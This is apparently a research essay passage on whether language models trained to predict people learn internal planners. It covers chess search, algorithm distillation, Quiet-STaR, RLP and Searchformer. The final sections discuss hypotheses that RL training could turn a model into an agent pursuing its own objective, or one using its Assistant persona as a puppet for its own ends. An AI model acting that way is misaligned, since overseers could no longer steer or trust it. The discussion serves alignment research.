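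U(π) = u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ)

Here τ is the imitation network's probabilities, π is the probabilities the search settles on, and u(π) is the player's expected result. The last term is a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities, and λ sets its size. If the value of each move, Q(a), is fixed, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

A large λ leaves the network's probabilities almost unchanged. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the move with the highest value.

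Suppose a network gives the pawn grab, queen trade and knight sacrifice probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but somewhat stronger players choose them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. The search gives the sacrifice a value of 1 and the other moves 0. Without search, the expected loss is 1.132 nats. With λ = 1, the network's probabilities become 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, and the loss falls to 1.041, almost the lowest possible. With λ = 0.25, the sacrifice's probability rises to 0.86 and the loss to 1.982.

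The search looks for White's best result at every λ. We can use predictive loss to decide how much influence to give the search, but the search never optimizes for it.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which approximately solves a similar problem with π and τ swapped in the penalty. A setting called c_puct controls how strongly the search favours the network's probabilities, and lower values give the search more influence. The results below are for the strongest original Maia network, with 50 simulated lines of play per move. The win rates are against the same network without search.

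| c_puct | Human moves matched | Predictive loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 1.440 | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% |

(To calculate the loss, they used a smoothed version of the search's output, because the search sometimes gives no visits at all to the move a person played, which would make the loss infinite.)

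A little search improved both prediction and play. More search kept improving play but made the predictions less accurate than the network's own without search. The same happened in Go, where the share of human moves matched rose from 57.8% to 58.5% and then fell to 57.1%, while the win rate rose to 96.4%.

This experiment is close to the proposal to run beam search on top of a trained model and check whether real text becomes more probable. Here the search improves the predictions by at most 0.022 nats, so planning can remove some of the loss that remains after training. The improvement was larger for stronger players and tended to be larger in slower games. For players rated 1900–1999, it was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points (with a standard error of about 0.6) in fifteen-minute games with extra time for each move. Jacob and colleagues attribute the larger improvement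 in slower games to people planning more when they have time, which leaves more for the search to add.

That supports the claim that predicting planners rewards planning, but the planning is still imitated. The search selects lines by the player's prospects, while the researchers compared settings by how well they predicted people. If a network learned such a planner internally, gradient descent could adjust the planner's influence as it adjusted β in the softmax example, and the network wouldn't need to represent its own loss.

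A better network can also improve predictions without an added search. Maia-3, for example, predicts human moves better than Allie does with its search.

Zhang and colleagues built Allie, which predicts a player's next move, how long the player will think and who will win. Its adaptive search examines more lines when it predicts that a person would think for longer, with an average of 50 per move. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, this version's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% to 43%. Against opponents rated 2500, it matched their strength much better than a version that divided the same total amount of search evenly across moves.

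Allie learned everything that guides this search from human games, including its estimates of who will win. Its extra strength comes from a program that its designers wrote to win games by using those estimates to choose moves.

In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give orders at the same time, Jacob and colleagues found that search could make play stronger without making predictions better. Their method considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and estimates the results with a network that also learned from human games. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network alone, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network.

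Search without the penalty also scored well but predicted human play poorly. Adding a very small penalty (λ = 0.001) raised its score by roughly 5% and its accuracy by roughly 6%. Staying somewhat close to human play can therefore help a player win when the other players behave like humans. This is another reason not to infer a planner's aim from its strength alone.

### Playing better than everyone in the data

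Even without search, a program can outperform the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input was the text of each game, without a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

A program can adjust such a network's move probabilities before drawing a move. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At very low temperatures, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

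At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the network with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap at all. (The ratings come from 300 games per network against Stockfish at three strengths, so they measure play against an engine, not people.)

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players contribute equally to the data. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise always plays the same blunder, a different one for each player. A network that imitates them exactly gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each blunder 0.20. Sampling from these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, as often as the players do. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises this to 57%, and T = 0.1 raises it to more than 99%. Lower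 temperatures favour the best move because the players' errors differ, so no single error is as probable as the best move.

This explanation doesn't require a planner, let alone a redirected one. The network learns the average of what the players do, and the program then concentrates the probability on the most likely choices. Training would oppose this sharpening, because the network's expected loss would rise from 1.332 to 1.391 nats if it reported the probabilities for T = 0.5 as its prediction.

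The same explanation implies that low temperatures should not help when players share a mistake. In the amateur's position, grabbing the pawn is the most common move, so a program that always played the likeliest move would grab the pawn and miss the knight sacrifice.

Shared mistakes may also explain why the third network failed to beat its cap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that players' moves in the same position varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The evidence is limited because they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

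The original Maia networks show a similar pattern. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest ones seem to outperform the players they imitate at low temperatures, but the strongest doesn't.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Stockfish to find where the improvement came from in games by the network with a cap of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The network's chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. We would expect this if low temperatures mainly prevent occasional blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

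They also prove that, in their setting, a network that matches the data perfectly can't outperform the best expert at T = 1. Its expected result is the average of the experts' results, and an average can't exceed the highest value. But the proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any input, and such a network can do better when that isn't true.

For example, suppose one player makes the right move 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another does the reverse. If each supplies 90% of the data in their stronger phase, a faithful network makes the right move 86% of the time in both phases, while each player averages 70% across the two. The network outperforms both players without any change in temperature, because the position is evidence about who is playing.

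The more recent *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The majority vote is an example of denoising, and the opening and endgame specialists are an example of selection. Abreu and colleagues study all three using simulated experts who each know different parts of a network of facts, and identify several kinds of diversity in the data that help a model outperform its sources. Generalization might require computation that no single expert performed, as factoring 8633 does in Yudkowsky's example, but that computation wouldn't need to have low loss as its goal.

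### Imitating a learner

The sources imitated so far had roughly fixed abilities. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate programs that were still learning. They ran reinforcement learning on thousands of separate tasks and recorded every observation, action and reward as the programs improved. The transformer learned to predict each action from a long stretch of the preceding record.

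Its training used ordinary predictive loss. Rewards appear in the transformer's input, but training doesn't score the transformer by how much reward it gets.

In one task, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 room. The learner wanders early in a record and later heads straight for the goal. To predict the next action well, the transformer has to infer from past rewards what the learner has discovered and how its behaviour will change.

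Laskin and colleagues then froze the transformer's weights and let it act in new tasks, with only its own past observations, actions and rewards as input. It got better from one episode to the next. In a harder task, it had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. It had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of locations, but it achieved near-optimal results on combinations that were mostly new to it.

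A transformer trained only on records of fully trained experts mostly failed to improve. The experts had already learned where the goal was, so their records contained no examples of searching for it. The transformer's context also had to cover several episodes to include the improvement it was supposed to predict.

The transformer needed less experience than the programs it imitated, but much of this apparent improvement came from how the researchers prepared the data. In the room tasks, the source program learned from 100 copies of the agent at once, and each record followed just one copy. That copy also benefited from the experience of the other 99, so it improved much faster than its own experience would have allowed.

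In another experiment, the source used a single copy, but Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode, which shortened each record from 2,000 episodes to 200. If the learner's success rate rose by 0.1 percentage points per episode, it would rise by one percentage point per episode in the shortened record. A transformer that continued this record faithfully would improve ten times as fast as the learner did.

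The transformer may also have explored more efficiently than its source. A learner that knows the goal's location probably won't head for a square where the transformer has already found no reward. Accurately predicting such a learner therefore shifts probability towards unexplored parts of the room, and an agent that acts on those predictions searches them.

So the results fit imitation of improvement, and they don't require a new objective. The source programs even ended with slightly better results than the transformer, given enough time. (Further training on rewards might push the transformer past them, but that would add a different training signal.)

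Still, the transformer did more than replay particular solutions. In one task with ten slot-machine arms, the rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms during training and under even-numbered arms during testing. The transformer learned to find the good arms nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. When Laskin and colleagues gave it a record of a partly trained agent in the room task, it kept improving until its behaviour was close to optimal.

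This is some of the best evidence that imitation can produce a general procedure for pursuing a goal. But the goal is the learner's reward, and nothing suggests that the transformer used the procedure to lower its own predictive loss. The transformer searched for the reward, whereas a system that minimized its long-run loss and expected its own actions to determine the record might stand still if that made its next actions easy to predict.

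That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a learner that has found the goal is also easy to predict. A better test would separate reward from predictability. Researchers could train a model on learners that came to prefer a rewarding corner, where they moved erratically, to an unrewarding corner, where they always moved the same way. A faithful imitator would increasingly go to the rewarding corner, while a model that optimized for low long-run loss would have a reason to go to the unrewarding one.

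## What changes when training rewards results?

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text. The model writes something, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Some of this training rewards reasoning that improves the model's predictions. More often, it rewards the model for solving a problem or pleasing a user.

Rewarding better predictions is a deliberate attempt to redirect a model's imitated reasoning towards prediction. A pre-trained model has learned ways of reasoning from people who reasoned in writing, and training then favours the ones that lower its loss on the text that follows.

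### Thinking before the next token

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) took Mistral 7B and trained it, mostly on technical web pages, to write a short hidden thought after every token of a text. At each point the model samples several thoughts, then predicts the next few tokens of the real text after each thought. A small added network sets how much each thought changes the prediction the model would have made without it. A thought's reward is the log probability it gives the true tokens minus the average log probability across the thoughts sampled at that point, so training reinforces thoughts that predict the text better than average.

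In one chemistry text, the model reached the words "can be" in a sentence about magnesium nitride and began to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen in its thought. This helped it predict that the text would go on to describe heating the metal.

The thoughts hardly improved predictions of the average token, but they helped more with difficult ones. Accuracy also rose on two tests the model hadn't trained on. It went from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

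Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts would give an optimal language model no advantage. Real models benefit because they can use thoughts to split a hard computation into steps. The reward covers several later tokens, but those tokens come from the recorded text, so a thought can't increase the reward by changing the text to something easier to predict.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the link to predictive loss exact. They compare the model's prediction after a thought with the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that hasn't seen the thought:

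reward = log p(true token | text, thought) − log p_copy(true token | text)

Averaged over what might come next, this reward equals the amount by which the thought lowers the predictive loss. In the amateur's chess position, a predictor that doesn't know whether Black could take White's queen gives the pawn grab a probability of 0.35. If a thought shows that the queen is safe, the probability rises to 0.60, and the reward is 0.54 if White grabs the pawn and −0.49 if White doesn't. Averaged over the cases where the queen is safe and where it isn't, the reward for this check is 0.148, which is the reduction in loss calculated earlier. The average reward for checking whether the knight sacrifice wins would be about 0.0006, no matter how much White would like to know the answer.

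Hatamizadeh and colleagues dropped the next-token loss and trained the model only through its thought tokens. This raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small pre-trained model, on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Continuing ordinary training on the same text gave 30.9%. The advantage held when ordinary training used the same amount of computation, and therefore 35 times as much text.

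A model with 12 billion parameters improved from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After both versions of the model received the same further training on reasoning, the gap shrank, with scores of 65.3% and 68.1%. Much of the initial gain may therefore have come from abilities that later training would have brought out anyway.

The third method trains a model to give a single guess. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model part of a mathematical text and told it to reason step by step about the next token. The model made eight attempts, and each earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the start of the true continuation and 0 otherwise. They began with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason at length, and skipped tokens that a smaller model predicted easily.

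After training, the model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly in the easiest of three test groups and 23.8% in the hardest. The original model, without reasoning, predicted 41.6% and 20.4% correctly.

Unlike predictive loss, training on this reward favours the likeliest token and gives no credit for assigning accurate probabilities to the others. In the amateur's position, a model that always answers "pawn grab" earns 0.60 on average, while one that gives each answer as often as the amateur plays it earns 0.46.

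Even so, the model's written thoughts are the clearest example so far of a search over predictions. In one of them, the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidate tokens for continuing a sentence, then explicitly compares them by how likely each is at that point in teaching materials.

### Does the predictive aim spread?

The criterion appears in the text partly because it was in the prompt. Training with *Quiet-STaR* or *RLP* could instead produce useful habits, such as recalling the relevant theorem, in a model that never compares thoughts by how much they would improve its prediction.

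Dong and colleagues' results also suggest that a reasoner can't simply adopt prediction as a new objective. When they first asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to reason about the next token, it got only 3.3% right in the easiest group, against 41.6% when it predicted without reasoning. Confusion about the task probably explains some of this gap, since different wordings of the prompt gave initial accuracies between 3% and 6%. But the reasoning became useful for prediction only after reinforcement learning.

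Continuing ordinary predictive training on the same mathematical texts lowered the model's accuracy on a separate set of reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%. Reinforcement learning on predictions instead raised it from 51.2% to 56.3%.

In this comparison, the model could already plan in writing, and more training on predictive loss seems to have suppressed that planning rather than redirected it towards prediction. This is probably because ordinary training doesn't let the model write a thought before each token, so it can't reward thoughts for being useful. It can only make the model's output more like the published solutions. The evidence is limited because the texts came from only 4,428 problems and the model may mainly have lost the habit of reasoning at length. The comparison also doesn't test planning inside a single pass through the network.

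It is harder to tell whether the aim spreads to other prompts. Dong and colleagues' model also improved at answering questions, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the text that follows an exam question is usually the right answer, so a model trying to answer correctly would score about the same as one trying to predict the text.

A better test would use questions where the two aims conflict. Researchers could show the model several of the amateur's games, then ask for White's best move in the position with the knight sacrifice. If training on predictions made the model recommend the pawn grab more often, it would be applying the predictive aim even when asked for advice. If it recommended the sacrifice but chose the pawn grab when asked to predict the amateur's move, its aim would depend on the prompt.

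*Quiet-STaR* might be more prone to such spreading, because its model thinks after every token, whatever the prompt. In some runs, accuracy on the two tests eventually fell during training. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts may have changed, since nothing in training tied them to answering questions. That could mean the thoughts were becoming more specialized for predicting web text, but nobody has checked.

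In all three methods, the reasoning happens in text that people can read. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a way to remove that text. The training gradually moves from easy to hard forms of reasoning, and its last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction, with no written thoughts. If the model still did the same reasoning internally, this training would be a way to produce redirection inside the network. But the model could instead learn shortcuts that give similar predictions, so researchers would have to examine its internal computation to tell which had happened.

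### Imitating a search, then improving it

Training that rewards solutions can push a model to stop copying the inefficiencies of the planners it learned from. Two experiments from 2024 show this in models that write out their searches as text, which lets researchers compare a model's searches before and after this training.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A-star keeps a list of positions to explore and picks the one with the fewest total steps, counting those taken so far and those estimated to remain. The researchers recorded each position the algorithm listed or explored, including dead ends, followed by the solution. A model with 45 million parameters learned to predict these records for Sokoban puzzles.

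Then they had the model write 32 searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest one ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original record, it replaced that record in the training data. They trained the model on the new data and repeated the process twice. They call the result Searchformer.

This second phase still used ordinary predictive loss, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The model still imitated searches, but a program now chose which ones based on their results.

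*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the game Countdown, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and trained a model with 250 million parameters on 500,000 of their searches, only 57% of which found a solution. This model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for a model trained only on correct solutions, without the searching.

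Gandhi and colleagues then improved the imitator, either by training it repeatedly on its own successful searches or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for correct, short searches.

| Measure | After imitating searches | After training on results |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles solved | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Sokoban puzzles solved optimally | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| Length of Sokoban search | About the same as A-star | 26.8% shorter than A-star |
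| Countdown problems solved | 51.3% | About 56–57% |

The shorter searches are the best-supported result for Sokoban. The rise in optimal solutions is less certain because each of those figures has a standard error of 1.6 points. For Countdown, training on results raised the model's success rate only to about the average for the programs it had imitated.

However, the training changed how the model searched. Both improved versions spent more time on positions favoured by one of the programs' two rules of thumb, which looks for numbers close to factors of the target. The searches of the version trained by reinforcement learning also overlapped less overall with those of the original programs.

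The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the recorded search had failed. One of the other programs might have solved many of these, so the more informative result is that the models solved about 4% of the problems that all 12 programs failed to solve.

In both experiments, training made the imitated search less like its source and more successful at the task. The target of the search didn't change, because A-star already searched for the shortest solution and the Countdown programs already searched for a way to reach the number. Imitation required the model to reproduce wasted steps that were in the records, whereas the second phase of training discouraged them. Training gave neither model an incentive to search for low predictive loss.

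### A reward that keeps pushing

The softmax player from earlier shows why rewards for success can take a planner further than prediction does. The player chooses the better of two moves with probability σ(β), with β = 1. Predictive loss stops pushing once the network's own β reaches 1. If the network instead chooses the moves itself and earns 1 for the better one, its expected reward is σ(β), and the derivative is

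σ(β) × (1 − σ(β))

This is positive at every β. At β = 1 it is 0.197, so training on reward makes the planner sharper than the player. At β = 3 it falls to 0.045, so training on reward would still raise β, though more weakly, while training on predictive loss would lower it.

Developers often add a KL penalty for departing from the original predictor, as Jacob and colleagues did in their chess search. If the penalty has size λ, the best β is 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the network ends at β = 3 and chooses the better move with probability 0.953.

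The expert in the earlier examples also chooses the better move at that rate. A network that had learned to predict both players could therefore reach it, and earn the same rewards, either by sharpening the planner it used for the amateur or by leaving its planners unchanged and behaving as though the player were the expert.

### A new goal or another character?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the second possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.) On this hypothesis, a model trained this way is still a predictor, but it predicts as though some extra condition were true, such as that the speaker is very helpful. The alternative is that the model becomes an agent that optimizes for reward. The difference matters because developers could make a predictor safer by choosing a different condition,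 but an agent might keep pursuing its own objective under any condition.

The paper describes the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain, and gives two ways it could fail. In the first, the model begins by predicting a helpful agent in full. Most of this prediction isn't needed to earn the reward, so training strips away everything except the agent's core optimization process, which now chooses the model's own actions. In the second, training favours simple models, and an agent that has a simple goal and works out what will be rewarded is simpler to describe than exactly the right helpful character. The first failure seems easier to prevent, because developers can mix in ordinary predictive training or use a KL penalty so that the model still has to predict everyone besides the helpful agent.

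The claim that reinforcement learning makes repurposing more likely seems partly right. When a model predicts White's move, White's planning is only evidence about that move, and something has to change before a search can control the output. When training rewards the model for its own moves, it reinforces a planner that picks good moves as soon as the planner controls them. In the Countdown experiment, the search controlled the output from the start, because the model's written search led directly to its answer. But this makes it easier to turn a planner towards whatever training rewards, and only methods like *RLP* reward lower predictive loss.

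Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a view closer to the conditioning hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A forum copy of the post, *The persona selection model*, sets out two opposing views, that the model only simulates the Assistant and that it uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. Marks and colleagues don't settle which view is right, and they are unsure how complete their theory is. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a commentary on the theory, notes that it leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

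Two papers support the claim that later training mostly works with what pre-training supplied. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions found early in pre-training could still steer the finished assistant, so later training hadn't replaced them. It had mainly weakened some traits, mostly at the stage where the model learns from comparisons between answers. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can detect emotional content equally well in models with only pre-training and in models tuned to follow instructions, although the tuning rearranged how the models represent it.

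These findings concern traits and emotions, and neither study tested planning. They are also weaker evidence against repurposing than they might seem, because repurposing reuses machinery from pre-training and so would also leave old representations at work in the finished model. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to know what the old machinery now does, as well as whether it is still there.

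In a 2026 experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's last layer. The result suggests that machinery for predicting weak players can be used for strong play after a small change. But the retraining wasn't reinforcement learning, and Maia-2 may not search at all. Selection also explains the result about equally well, since Maia-2 could already predict strong players in those positions.

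The Countdown problems that none of the 12 programs solved are harder to explain with a strict version of selection. A model that only picked one program and imitated it faithfully would solve none of them. A model that switched between programs partway through, or combined their rules of thumb, could solve some. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a looser version of the persona view that allows for this, in which later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The looser the view is, the less it differs from repurposing, since a planner could be one of the fragments.

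A sharper test would use a chess predictor that receives players' ratings. Researchers could reward it for winning, but only when the rating is set to expert. If training only selected a stronger player to imitate, the network shouldn't play much better than its best predictions did before training, and its forecasts of beginners should stay about as accurate. If training rebuilt a shared planner to win, the network could play much better than that, but its forecasts of beginners would probably get worse unless something else in the network corrected for the change. Repeating the experiment with a reward for accurate predictions would show whether training can turn a planner towards low loss as easily as towards winning.
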